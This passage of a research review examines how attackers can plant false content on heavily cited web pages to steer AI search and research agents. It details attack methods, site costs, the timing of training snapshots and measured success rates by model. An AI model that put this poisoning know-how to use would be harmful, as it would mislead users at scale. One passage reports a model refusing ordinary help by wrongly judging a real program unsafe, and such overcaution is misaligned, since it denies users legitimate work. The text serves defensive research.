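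Even after agents were exposed to the planted content, the attack worked less often for some subjects than for others. The agents' reports named an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30% of exposed runs, depending on the agent, and an invented roadside-assistance company in 45% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model is less likely to accept an unknown cryptocurrency as legitimate than an unknown roadside-assistance company.

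A second experiment shows more clearly that an attack is limited by how often the planted text reaches the system. After an early draft of the study came out, moderators of online communities about medical supplements reported that people were already trying such manipulation. Zhang and colleagues took 460 questions from such communities and simulated an attack promoting a nonexistent compound. Co-STORM received the planted text for 99 questions (21.5%) and named the compound in 46 reports (10%).

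Uptake was 46.5%, close to the 50.6% in the main test, so lower exposure accounted for almost all of the drop from 30.7% to 10%. The 460 questions were much more varied than the rewordings in a cluster, so the agent retrieved a wider variety of pages. A page that is a hub for people who want to cancel one company's internet service may not be a hub for any broader subject.

#### What remains untested on commercial agents

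Zhang and colleagues could not run the attack on OpenAI's and Google's deep-research agents because those agents search from the companies' own servers, where an outsider cannot substitute an altered page. The team would have had to post false recommendations on real websites and wait for search engines to index them, which it considered unethical.

For the commercial agents, the researchers could only count citations, using the same 176 questions. Google's agent gave 5,157 citations, 12.1% of them to user-generated pages. It cited 102 such pages for more than one question in a cluster, with at least one in every cluster, and cited a single video about cancelling Xfinity internet service 19 times. OpenAI's agent gave 748 citations, only three of them to user-generated pages. Google's agent therefore appears to give this kind of attacker far more opportunities, although OpenAI's may read pages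 that it does not cite.

Zhang and colleagues also did not simulate or measure two things that could stop a real attack. Moderators may delete a planted comment before a search engine indexes it, and the search engine may take a long time to index it or stop ranking the page.

### Articles published on live websites

Liu and colleagues tested commercial systems from end to end by publishing on real websites. In April 2026 they posted 27 articles on nine sites that AI search platforms cite often and that let ordinary users publish. Nine articles described an invented engineering concept, nine described an invented keyboard, and nine argued about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Each article contained distinctive names and numbers that appeared nowhere else, so any answer that repeated one must have drawn on that article. The subjects were harmless, and the researchers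 later deleted the articles.

The team then put the same questions to ten platforms every day for a week. Eight of the ten cited an article about the invented concept. DeepSeek cited none of the articles, and Qwen cited only those on the other two subjects. Of the 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited one of the articles, and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

| Subject | Platforms that cited the articles | Answers that cited an article | Answers that repeated a planted detail |
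|---|---|---|---|
| Invented engineering concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| AI and junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages in the table count only the answers a platform gave from the day it first cited an article on that subject. They leave out platforms that never cited one, so they overstate how well the articles performed overall. They also show that the results depended heavily on the subject. The invented concept accounts for 129 of the 176 answers that cited an article and at least 66 of the 75 that repeated a planted detail.

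Liu and colleagues suggest that existing web discussion of AI and programming jobs diluted the effect of their articles on that subject. The keyboard results complicate this explanation, because answers rarely repeated the planted details even though nobody had written about the keyboard before. The keyboard questions asked for comparisons and buying advice, so real keyboards probably competed for space in the answers. The questions, the novelty of the subject and the amount of competing material all varied together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

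Platforms also differed in how they used an article once they had found it. Perplexity cited an article in 37.1% of its later answers about the invented concept but never repeated a planted detail. Doubao repeated a planted detail in 65.7% of its later answers. ChatGPT cited an article in 35% and repeated a planted detail in 10%.

Liu and colleagues repeated the exercise with ten more invented subjects, including a television show, a snack shop and a bookstore, and published three posts on each. For nine of the ten, at least one answer cited a post or repeated a detail from one. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated something from it. These rates are high partly because the questions named things that existed only in the planted posts, so a platform that found anything relevant was likely to find those posts. If someone asked which antivirus program to buy, planted posts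 would have to compete with thousands of genuine pages.

#### After the articles came down

Some platforms cited the articles within a day, while others took more than five days. The team deleted all 27 articles after the eleventh day and kept asking questions until the fifteenth. Citations fell after the deletion, and those of the articles about programmers had disappeared by the twelfth day. Doubao kept citing the deleted articles about the invented concept until the experiment ended, and several other platforms continued to cite them at a low level.

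Liu and colleagues think the platforms were probably using stored copies of the pages or an outdated index. Deleting a corrupted page therefore ends its influence only after a delay that varies between platforms and that the website's moderators do not control.

### How much heavy use contributes

Zhang and colleagues altered only the pages that each agent retrieved most often, so their experiment does not directly measure how much heavy use increases the effect of planted text. A rough estimate is still possible. If Co-STORM retrieved a little-used page for only one of the 11 questions in a cluster, and was as likely to repeat text from it as from the popular page (50.6%), the planted text would appear in about 9.1% × 50.6% = 4.6% of reports, compared with 30.7% for the popular page. Equal uptake is plausible but untested, because agents might trust a rarely retrieved specialist page more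 or less than a busy forum thread.

Liu and colleagues directly compared sites that the AI platforms often cited with sites that they rarely or never cited. They wrote five pairs of articles about little-known travel destinations and put one article from each pair on each kind of site. The two articles in a pair matched in length, structure and timing but gave conflicting details. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site was the first to show up in an answer. If the choice of site made no difference, that would happen about 3% of the time.

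The team then added more articles on the little-cited side to see how many it would take to get a response. The most successful of these sites needed 20. The least successful was a self-hosted blog, where 40 articles went uncited for a week. These numbers don't establish a general ratio between the two kinds of site, because each comes from a single destination and a single pair of sites. A search engine that visits popular sites more often would also produce the same pattern even if the platforms had no preference of their own, though the cause of the advantage hardly matters to someone trying to reach readers.

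Publishing more on an often-cited site brought diminishing returns. Liu and colleagues gave six invented products between one and 20 articles each, all on the same site. The product with one article received 24 citations, and the product with 20 articles received 128, about five times as many. Each product had a different number of articles, so some of the difference in citations may reflect the products themselves.

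Both studies support premise 4. Zhang and colleagues show that one frequently retrieved page can influence a large share of answers to closely related questions. Liu and colleagues show that a new page on an often-cited site is more likely to reach AI answers than the same page elsewhere. Neither study shows one edited page influencing answers across unrelated subjects, and the supplement test suggests that a page's influence fades quickly as questions become more varied.

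### False documents placed among the search results

Other researchers have measured uptake in more controlled experiments, where the agent is certain or nearly certain to find the false document. These experiments show what can happen once an agent reaches a corrupted source. They don't measure the effect of heavy use, since any page would work as well if the agent always retrieved it.

For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four small artificial webs with 15,476 articles on 77 sites. All the people, laws and companies were invented, so a model could not answer from memory. Six OpenAI models each answered 587 questions ten times with ordinary search results, and ten times with one false article at the top of the first results page. The models could search and read without limit, and several true articles contradicted the false one.

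*DRNOISE* (2026) used 100 research tasks in a closed collection of documents. Two separate chains of records led to each correct answer, but no single record stated it. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking report that stated a wrong answer outright. Agents saw this report only if their own searches returned it.

| Experiment | Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it |
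|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Ozgur | GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| | o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| | o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| | GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| *DRNOISE* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| | MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |

The table leaves out three models that could rarely do the tasks even without interference. A single false document cut every other model's accuracy to 26% or less. The agents did little to check it. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 searches and page visits per question in the artificial web without the false article and 6.61 with it, and the models remained confident in their wrong answers. In *DRNOISE*, agents that accepted the false answer tended to search less, and some accepted it after retrieving records that disproved it.

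Shah and Ozgur also gave 50 of the questions to people, who used the same search tool. The participants answered 98% correctly without the false article and 93% with it. The sample is small and comes from one of the four artificial webs, but it shows that the questions were still answerable with the false article present.

Both designs make it hard for the agents to reach the true answer. The false document gives a complete answer, while the agents have to assemble the true one from several documents and have no knowledge of their own to check either against. On the real web, many correct facts are stated plainly on many pages, so the drops in accuracy are closer to a worst case than to an estimate of everyday harm.

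*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-source research agents on 100 real research topics. For each topic, the researchers wrote documents supporting a false conclusion and added them to the material the agents could search. They ran each agent with three language models. With one document added, 54.7% of reports endorsed the false conclusion as their own, compared with none when no documents were added.

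Zhu and colleagues also tested Google's commercial agent, Gemini Deep Research, which Zhang and colleagues could not attack. They supplied the false documents directly as source files and left the agent's normal web search on. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one false document and 54% when given three. The test does not show that the agent would find such a document on the web, and the agent may give more weight to a user's own files than to search results.

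Documents that looked like social-media posts persuaded the open-source agents less often (37.5%) than documents that looked like research papers (61.0%). Content planted on the pages that strangers can most easily edit may therefore persuade agents at a lower rate than these experiments' headline figures.

#### One source or several

An attacker who corrupts one hub controls only one of the sources behind each answer, so the effect depends partly on how much agreement between sources agents require. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* with SearchGEO, a system that replaces up to three of the ten results of a real search with fabricated pages recommending a particular product or service. The 44 questions concern health, finance, law and consumer technology. The design assumes that the attacker's pages appear in the results, so it also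 does not measure reach.

Adding different sources that agreed with one another made Google's Gemini 3 Flash more likely to recommend the product, but repeating the same fabricated source did not. In one version of the attack, the success rate rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three. A single hub can therefore reach many answers while counting as only one source in each.

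Extra documents made much less difference to Zhu and colleagues' open-source agents, where the rate rose from 54.7% with one document to 61.0% with three and then fell slightly, but the rate for Gemini Deep Research doubled. In both studies, a false document's position in the results made little difference. This casts some doubt on Shah and Ozgur's suggestion that their models failed because they trusted the top result, which was the only position they tested.

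Conflicting sources do not reliably make models cautious either. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), three AI models forecast real-world events after reading news articles. When they read one fake article, 86% of their forecasts went in the direction it argued for. That share was 87% when they also read a genuine article, and 44% when they instead read a second fake that argued the opposite. With the two opposing fakes, the models declined to pick a side in only 31% of cases, compared with 68% when they had read no fake articles.

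### Whether newer models resist better

Zhang and colleagues ran their attack on a model from 2024, and current models may do better. The best evidence for this comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested 13 recent models with 264 attacks each. The success rate ranged from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 31.4% (Gemini 3 Flash), with an average of 13.4%. Among each company's models, the more capable one was harder to fool.

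| Company | Cheaper models | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 12.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-nano: 6.4% | GPT-5.4-mini: 0.8% |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash: 20.1% | V4 Pro: 9.1% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash: 31.4%; Gemini 3.5 Flash: 25.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 21.2% |

This pattern is related more to a model's capability and price than to its age. The clearest comparison between an older and a newer model of the same kind is between Google's two Flash models. The attack success rate fell from 31.4% for the older model to 25.8% for the newer one, but that difference is 15 attacks out of 264 and could be due to chance. The newer model also did worse against one type of attack.

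Resistance in one test also does not predict resistance in another. DeepSeek V4 Flash fell for fewer of the SearchGEO attacks than Gemini 3.5 Flash, but in *DRNOISE* it accepted the false answer on 98.1% of the tasks it could otherwise solve, compared with 72.6% for Gemini. This is probably because the SearchGEO questions concern real products and services, so a model can draw on what it already knows, whereas in *DRNOISE* it has only the documents.

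Such resistance can be narrow, as it was for GPT-5.4-mini. The model searched very little in the main test, so Chen and colleagues suspect that it relied on prior knowledge. They then planted pages praising nonexistent "skills" (add-ons that users install to extend what an agent can do) and asked the model to recommend skills. It recommended the fake skill in 17 of 18 cases, and the larger GPT-5.5 did so in 16. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended none, but it also refused to help in eight of ten cases with no planted content, because it took OpenClaw, a real agent program, to be fake or unsafe. Some of its apparent resistance may be a general suspicion of unfamiliar names.

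Later Claude models do not clearly continue that record. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) asked models questions that nobody could answer with confidence and recorded how often they committed to an answer anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 4.2% of the time with little evidence, 70.8% with fabricated evidence and 62.5% with genuine evidence, so it seems to have responded more to the presence of evidence than to its quality. Claude Opus 4.8 was more cautious, committing 33.3% of the time with fabricated evidence. DeepSeek V3.2 and two Grok models never committed to an answer.

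In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge whether claims were true. When one of the ten passages a model retrieved was false, 40.2% of verdicts were wrong, compared with 7.9% when all the passages were genuine. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash lost more accuracy in *DRNOISE* than these older models did, but the tasks are too different to show that models have become worse.

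Some recent models resist some attacks almost completely, and the choice of model can matter more than any other feature of the agent. But no experiment has run the same test on several generations of one company's models, and none has repeated Zhang and colleagues' attack on frequently retrieved pages with a current model. Newer models might well repeat planted text less often, but they would retrieve the altered page just as often unless they also searched differently.

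## Whether heavily used sources are easier or harder to corrupt

Premise 5 is that corrupting a heavily used source takes an attacker less effort than gaining the same reach elsewhere. The comparison with hub-dominated networks assumes this, because in the standard model an attacker can delete a hub as easily as any other node. On the web, a popular page may be harder to corrupt than an obscure one, because thousands of people may watch it, while the obscure page may go unchecked for years.

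### The cost of each changed answer

For an attacker with a limited budget, the useful figure is the cost of each answer that the planted text changes:

cost per changed answer = cost of the edit ÷ (answers per day × reach × uptake × days the text stays in use)

Suppose agents write 1,000 answers a day on some subject and repeat planted text half the times they retrieve it. One well-guarded page has a reach of 40%. Editing it costs $200, because the attacker needs an account with a long history and a writer who knows the subject. Moderators remove the text after an hour. Ten obscure pages each have a reach of 1%. Editing one of them costs $10, and the edit lasts 30 days.

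| | Guarded hub, text lasts an hour | Ten obscure pages, text lasts 30 days | Same hub, text lasts 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $200 | $100 | $200 |
| Answers changed per day while the text is up | 200 | 50 | 200 |
| Answers changed in total | about 8 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Cost per changed answer | $24 | 7 cents | 3 cents |

The guarded hub is by far the worst target, although it has 40 times the reach of any other page. It becomes the best target if the planted text survives for more than 15 days. An attacker who needs many agents to make the same mistake at once might still pay to corrupt the hub rather than the obscure pages, because it changes four times as many answers a day while the text is up.

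### How quickly Wikipedia removes false content

Wikipedia is heavily used, and many researchers have studied its defences. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied 21,218 English Wikipedia articles about invented people, places and events, all of which editors had flagged as hoaxes and deleted. Trusted volunteers check new articles, usually within an hour of their creation. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of that check, but 1% survived for more than a year.

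The few hoaxes that survive matter to an attacker who can make many attempts. If 1% of hoaxes last at least 365 days, the average hoax lasts at least 3.65 days, even though most disappear within an hour. At that average, the hub edit in the example would cost at most 27 cents per changed answer instead of $24, though this could still be four times the cost on the obscure pages. The true average is probably higher, because the data include only hoaxes that somebody eventually found.

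Popularity seems to help slightly in getting hoaxes removed. Among hoaxes that lasted at least a week, Kumar and colleagues found that those with more daily views tended to disappear sooner, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). But popular subjects may also attract more hoaxes. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (Elebiary and Ciampaglia, 2023) compared 83 hoaxes with genuine articles created on the same days. Views of related articles were more concentrated in the week before creation for the hoaxes than for the genuine articles, which suggests that hoaxers respond to what people are reading about.

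These studies cover whole invented articles, but someone attacking a heavily used page would usually add a false statement to it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) measured how long edits to the English Wikipedia lasted before another editor reversed them. About 32% of the reversals took more than an hour. The figure includes ordinary disagreements between editors as well as vandalism, so it is only a rough guide to how long planted text would last.

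Wikipedia editors remove obscenities within minutes, but errors that look credible last much longer. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) tracked citations of retracted scientific papers and found that the median time before editors corrected them was 3.68 years. Editors took longer when other academics had cited the paper often, perhaps because such a source seems harder to challenge. A planted claim with a plausible reference resembles these citations more than it resembles obscenities.

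#### Copies made before a correction

Removing a malicious edit quickly does not help if an AI developer already has a copy of the page that includes it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* describes an attack on the copies of Wikipedia that developers use as training data. Wikipedia makes these copies on the 1st and 20th of each month, going through the articles in a regular order. An attacker can therefore predict when an article will be copied, usually to within about half an hour, and edit it just beforehand. By the study's estimate, attackers could have inserted text into 6.5% of English articles this way, though editing limits and account blocks would probably have kept the actual share well below that.

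Search companies don't publish when they will copy each page. If an index copies a page once a day at an unpredictable time, an edit that lasts an hour has a 1-in-24 chance of being copied and staying in the index for a day. Its average exposure is therefore one hour, the same as if agents read the live page. An attacker who could predict the copying would get a full day's exposure, and the cost in the example would fall from $24 to $1 per changed answer.

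#### Obscure pages on a popular site

The most elaborate known failure of Wikipedia's defences happened on its Chinese edition, where an editor called Zhemao wrote more than 200 connected articles about invented Russian history, including a silver mine that never existed. Zhang and colleagues report that the articles went undiscovered for over a decade, but Elebiary and Ciampaglia date them from 2019. Zhemao claimed to have a doctorate from Moscow and used several other accounts to support the deception. Other editors checked that the articles had references, but not that the obscure works cited supported them. A novelist exposed the articles in 2022 after trying to verify that the mine existed.

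Wikipedia was already one of the world's most visited sites, but few readers of its Chinese edition knew enough about medieval Russia to notice a problem. The case therefore supports both sides of the argument, because a popular site carried false content for years, but on pages that few experts read. Wikipedia's 49% reach in one of the citation audits is weak evidence of how closely anyone watches a particular article.

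The protection also depends on Wikipedia's community of editors. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (2025) studied changes to a copy of the Russian Wikipedia that operates without that community's governance, which earlier researchers had found crucial in resisting organized disinformation. An agent that retrieves such a copy gets text that looks like Wikipedia's but lacks this protection.

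### What Reddit's moderators can do

Reddit's defences depend on each community's volunteer moderators as well as the company. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a community about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new standalone posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides (compounds sold for purposes such as muscle growth and weight loss). They blamed companies that posted there to influence AI answers, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*.

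According to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026), the moderators described campaigns that began with a vague, popular question, such as whether vitamin D deserves its reputation. Marketers added brand names once the thread had attracted genuine replies. Some used accounts they had "warmed up" by first posting on unrelated subjects. The moderators now confine peptide discussions to weekly threads, but older threads remain, and AI systems may have already indexed them.

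The episode shows that heavy use attracts defenders as well as attackers. The defence also restricted genuine users, who could no longer start a discussion, and one moderator worried about punishing people who had done nothing wrong. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Tingwei Zhang points out that a planted restaurant recommendation looks just like a real one, so moderators cannot ban it without banning ordinary recommendations too.

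Reddit also removes manipulation across the whole site. The company says its automated systems catch roughly 25,000 posts and comments a day and cancel nearly two million fake votes, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026). These totals count only the manipulation that Reddit caught. Votes can move a comment towards the top of a thread, where, as Zhang and colleagues note, search snippets are more likely to include it. They also cite research in which Reddit's more institutionalized communities policed misinformation much more actively, while others kept voting up unreliable content.

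### How easily strangers can publish on the most cited sites

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues tested how hard it was to publish on 22 platforms linked to frequently cited sites. They tried to register three accounts on each platform and publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. Fifteen platforms had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting. On 18, post review took minutes or caused no visible delay.

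The table shows six heavily cited sites, with the number of citations each received in the audit of ten AI platforms.

| Site | Citations | Requirement for an account | Limit on posting | Risk of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 572 | email address | enough "karma", a score based on other users' votes | high |
| YouTube | 497 | Google account | none found for videos | low |
| Baijiahao | 290 | phone number | 15 posts a day | low |
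| Sina | 270 | registration blocked on its blog service | – | – |
| SMZDM | 268 | phone number | none found | medium: the site may hide posts |
| NetEase | 250 | proof of identity | 6 posts a day | high |

The more heavily cited sites were not consistently better protected. Reddit was the most cited of the six and one of the harder sites to post on, but YouTube was a close second and was open to almost anyone. If anything, the most cited sites were more open than those ranked just below them. On average, 8.2 of the ten sites that each AI platform cited most let ordinary users publish, compared with 4.5 of the next ten.

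These tests concern new posts, and a new YouTube video does not start with the reach of a popular one. But in the experiment described in the previous section, new posts on often-cited sites reached AI answers sooner than matching posts on little-cited sites. Even the best of the little-cited sites needed 20 posts to get any response.

Liu and colleagues also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented research topic. Within 28 minutes, the firm had published 13 posts (about $1.08 each) on five platforms, including four that AI systems often cite. Within an hour of the posts' delivery, Doubao had cited one of them and repeated invented terms from it. The firm used accounts with a history of posts on unrelated subjects, so using accounts that look trustworthy need not be expensive.

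If posts cost the same everywhere, 20 posts on a little-cited site would cost about $22, compared with $1.08 for one on an often-cited site. The often-cited site would be cheaper to use unless its posts cost more than 20 times as much. This comparison is the strongest evidence for premise 5, but the 20-post figure comes from one little-known travel destination, a subject with few competing pages. The price comes from a single purchase, which is not enough to tell how often such campaigns succeed.

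### Popular sources or neglected subjects

A rival explanation is that attacks succeed where a subject has few sources, whether or not those sources are popular. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2019) describes search terms for which little relevant information exists, so that anyone who publishes on them can dominate the results. This would explain why Liu and colleagues had much more success with an invented concept than with a widely debated question.

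A page can have little reach overall and still dominate one subject:

overall reach = sum over subjects of (subject's share of all questions × page's recurrence within that subject)

The YouTube video that OmniThink retrieved for every question about two vacuum cleaners is an example. Those questions made up 11 of the 176 in the experiment, so the video's overall reach was about 6%. If one question in 100,000 on the real web concerned these vacuum cleaners, the video's reach would be 0.001%. A list of the most used sources would not include it, yet a company that sold vacuum cleaners would want to influence it more than almost any page on Wikipedia.

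Such a local hub can form outside a data void. The agent kept returning to one video even though many other vacuum cleaner reviews exist. Those reviews would give the agent a chance to notice that a planted claim was odd. In a data void, a planted page is easy to retrieve and nothing contradicts it, so both reach and uptake are likely to be high.

#### The Pravda network

The best-known test case for the two explanations is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. The sites published around 3.6 million articles in 2024 but had few human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, suggested that their intended audience might be AI systems, and called the practice "LLM grooming".

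In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that it had asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their 450 answers, and 56 of the 450 linked directly to false stories on the network's sites. NewsGuard concluded that the network had gotten its propaganda into Western AI tools by publishing so much of it.

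Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, which repeated false claims in 5% of answers and referred to the network's sites in 8%. Most of those references came when the chatbots had few better sources, and the chatbots often identified the material as disinformation. On this reading, the network benefits much more from gaps in reliable coverage than from the volume of its articles.

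The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference in the results. NewsGuard selected claims that the network was already promoting, and wrote some of its prompts as a person trying to spread them would. That design is good at finding failures but is a poor guide to how often ordinary users encounter them. Many of the answers that repeated a false claim included no link to the network, so the chatbots may have found the claim elsewhere. Alyukov and colleagues ran a small study and did not test whether the articles had affected the models' training.

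Both readings count against premise 5 as a general rule, because the network's influence came from little-used websites, but they lead to different remedies. If the network succeeds through volume, AI companies should block it. If it succeeds because of voids in the available information, blocking it would leave the same gaps for someone else to fill, and publishing reliable information on neglected subjects would help more.

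Premise 5 therefore holds for popular sites that let strangers publish easily and leave their posts up. It does not hold for popular pages whose editors quickly recognize false content, and it is irrelevant to an attacker interested only in a subject few people have written about.

### What theory suggests about protecting hubs

The same inequality that makes hubs attractive to attackers can make a network cheaper to defend. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2002), in *Immunization of complex networks*, studied an infection that spreads along links and from which nodes recover but can catch it again. They compared immunizing nodes at random with immunizing those that have the most links. If λ is the rate at which an infected node infects each neighbour, relative to its rate of recovery, the share that a defender must immunize at random to stop the infection is:

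1 − 1 ÷ (λκ)

Here κ is the same measure of inequality that determined how well a network survives random failures. In the earlier example network, where 1% of nodes were hubs with 103 links each and the rest had three, κ was about 29. With λ = 0.1, a defender choosing nodes at random would have to immunize about 65% of them. Immunizing only the hubs would be enough, because it would lower κ among the remaining nodes to about 2.5 and bring λκ below 1.

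This result applies to agents only if false claims spread between them, for example when agents publish answers that other agents retrieve. If agents read sources separately, protecting a source prevents only the errors that source would have caused. The benefit can still be large. In the earlier example with 1,000 sources, corrupting the source with 40% reach affected 20% of answers. If that source could not be corrupted, the worst attack on any other single source would affect about 0.5% of answers.

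*Attack, Defence, and Contagion in Networks* (Goyal and Vigier, 2014) models a defender who chooses the links in a network and divides a limited amount of protection among its nodes. An attacker then chooses where to attack, and the forces that capture one node can move on to its neighbours. The defender wants to keep the nodes connected because one large network is worth more than separate pieces. In a wide range of circumstances, the best design is a star, in which every other node links only to the centre, with all the protection at the centre. An attacker who captures an outer node must then defeat that protection to reach any other node.

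The best network can be the one most dependent on a single hub. Goyal and Vigier find that several hubs or separate networks work better in other cases, depending on each side's resources and on how attacks succeed.

#### Without contagion

Much of the star's advantage comes from stopping an attack as it spreads, which matters less if agents do not pass errors to one another. A simpler model without spread isolates the rest of the advantage. Suppose that an attacker who uses a units against a source protected by d units corrupts it with probability a ÷ (a + d), and that the attacker has 1 unit in total and the defender has 9.

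If every agent relies on one source, the attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting all the answers. If ten sources each supply a tenth of the answers and receive a tenth of the protection, the attacker does best by dividing the attack equally among them. Each source then has a 10% chance of being corrupted, and the expected share of corrupted answers is still 10%. Concentration therefore doesn't change the average damage, but it replaces frequent small failures with a rare total one.

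Concentration lowers the expected damage if protecting each source takes a fixed amount of effort, such as building software to detect vandalism. Suppose this effort is half a unit per source. With one source, the defender has 8.5 units left and the expected damage is 10.5%. With ten sources, the defender has only 4 units left to divide among them, and the expected damage rises to 20%.

### When concentration helps the defender

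These results favour relying on a few sources only if protection takes fewer resources to provide in one place than in many. Wikipedia fits this assumption fairly well, because the same software and volunteers can check edits to any article. Reddit fits it less well, because separate groups of volunteers do much of the work. The moderators of r/biohackers, for example, don't protect a forum about dating apps.

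The protection must also grow at least as fast as the source's value to attackers. In the guarded-page example, quick removal more than offset the page's 40 times greater reach. If the false text had been as hard to spot as a citation of a retracted paper, the page would have been the easiest target.

In the models, one defender both designs the network and assigns the protection, but on the web, AI companies decide which sources their agents use, while Wikipedia's editors and Reddit's moderators do most of the work of protecting those sites. In the second 404 Media article, Harold Triedman, one of Zhang's co-authors, describes this as AI systems exporting their trust to other people's moderation. An AI company can still choose hubs that strangers cannot edit, or pay for better moderation of hubs that strangers can edit. If it only sends more agents to a volunteer-run forum, it raises the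 reward for attacking the forum without giving the moderators more help.

Protected sources also help only with the questions they cover. An agent that relies on Wikipedia for history still has to look elsewhere for the best way to cancel an internet contract, and an attacker can plant false information in those other sources.

Finally, the defender must be able to tolerate an occasional total failure. In the simple model, the one-source and ten-source designs produce the same average share of corrupted answers, so the choice between them depends on whether a thousand wrong answers at once do more harm than a thousand spread over a year.

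## When many agents are wrong together

Premise 6 is that a corrupted source causes errors that coincide, and that these errors do harm that scattered errors would not. The two claims need separate tests because errors can coincide without making each other worse.

Errors are separate when they have nothing to do with one another, as when one agent misreads a shop's opening hours and another gives a different user the wrong train time. Errors are correlated when they occur together more often than they would by chance. Grokipedia's outdated article on SpaceX could cause correlated errors, because every agent that relied on it would tell its user that the company had not gone public. Each user would still be harmed only by their own wrong answer. A failure is systemic when errors do more harm together than they would separately. In April 2013, a false tweet led so many traders and trading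 programs to sell at once that prices fell across the US stock market, even for investors who had never seen the tweet.

### Why agreement loses value when agents share a source

A common way to check a doubtful answer is to ask someone else. This works well if errors are independent. Five agents that are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions give a correct majority about 94% of the time, because the majority is wrong only when at least three of them fail on the same question.

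Now suppose that all the agents rely on one source, which is wrong on 10% of questions. Every agent gets those questions wrong. On the rest, each agent still makes a mistake of its own one time in nine, which keeps its overall accuracy at 80%.

| Number of agents | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, one shared source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 25 | 99.96% | just under 90% |
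| No limit | approaches 100% | never above 90% |

Adding agents that share a source cancels out their individual mistakes but not errors in the source. A second opinion is also much less useful, because two agents that agree are wrong 13.5% of the time when they share the source, compared with 5.9% when they are independent.

The column for independent errors follows the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, which states that if voters are independent and each is more often right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, object that real voters are not independent, because common causes such as shared evidence affect them all. They prove under weaker assumptions that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". In the column for the shared source, accuracy also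 rises towards a limit below 100%. *Jury Theorems*, an encyclopedia article, also describes versions in which a small group does best. This can happen, for example, when some questions mislead most voters, because a larger group is more reliably wrong on those questions.

The 90% limit assumes that the source determines every agent's answer, but even a heavily used source rarely does. In the earlier example, corrupting the most used source put a false claim into 20% of answers. Someone who asked many agents the same question would still get a correct majority if the other answers were right. One corrupted source makes the majority wrong only when its reach times its uptake exceeds one half for that question. But few users ask many agents, and asking the same system twice is a weaker check because repeated runs share many sources.

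### The effective number of agents

Statisticians summarize correlated errors with an effective number. For n agents whose errors have an average pairwise correlation ρ, it is:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, the errors are independent and the effective number is n. If ρ is 1, the agents always fail together and the effective number is 1. For 100 agents with ρ = 0.2, it is 100 ÷ 20.8, or about 4.8. Adding more agents barely helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which here is 5.

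The formula measures how much the share of wrong agents varies from question to question. If 100 independent agents are each wrong 10% of the time, that share has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so more than 20 are rarely wrong on the same question. With a correlation of ρ = 0.2, the standard deviation is almost 14 points, about the same as for five independent agents. The average share is 10% in both cases, but correlation concentrates the wrong answers on fewer questions.

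The effective number is a poor guide to how often a majority fails. Suppose three agents are each wrong on 20% of questions, and any two of them are both wrong on 8%. The correlation is then 0.25 and the effective number is 2, but the share of questions that all three get wrong can still vary widely.

| How the errors overlap | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The three never fail on the same question | 0% | 24% |
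| Whenever two fail, the third fails too | 8% | 8% |

A corrupted source that all three agents use produces the second pattern. The majority is wrong less often than in the first pattern, but when it is wrong, no agent disagrees, so the user gets no warning. In the first pattern, one agent dissents whenever the majority is wrong.

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all models fail together. In the study, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted only 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small sample, but the result suggests that an effective number can make a group look safer than it is.

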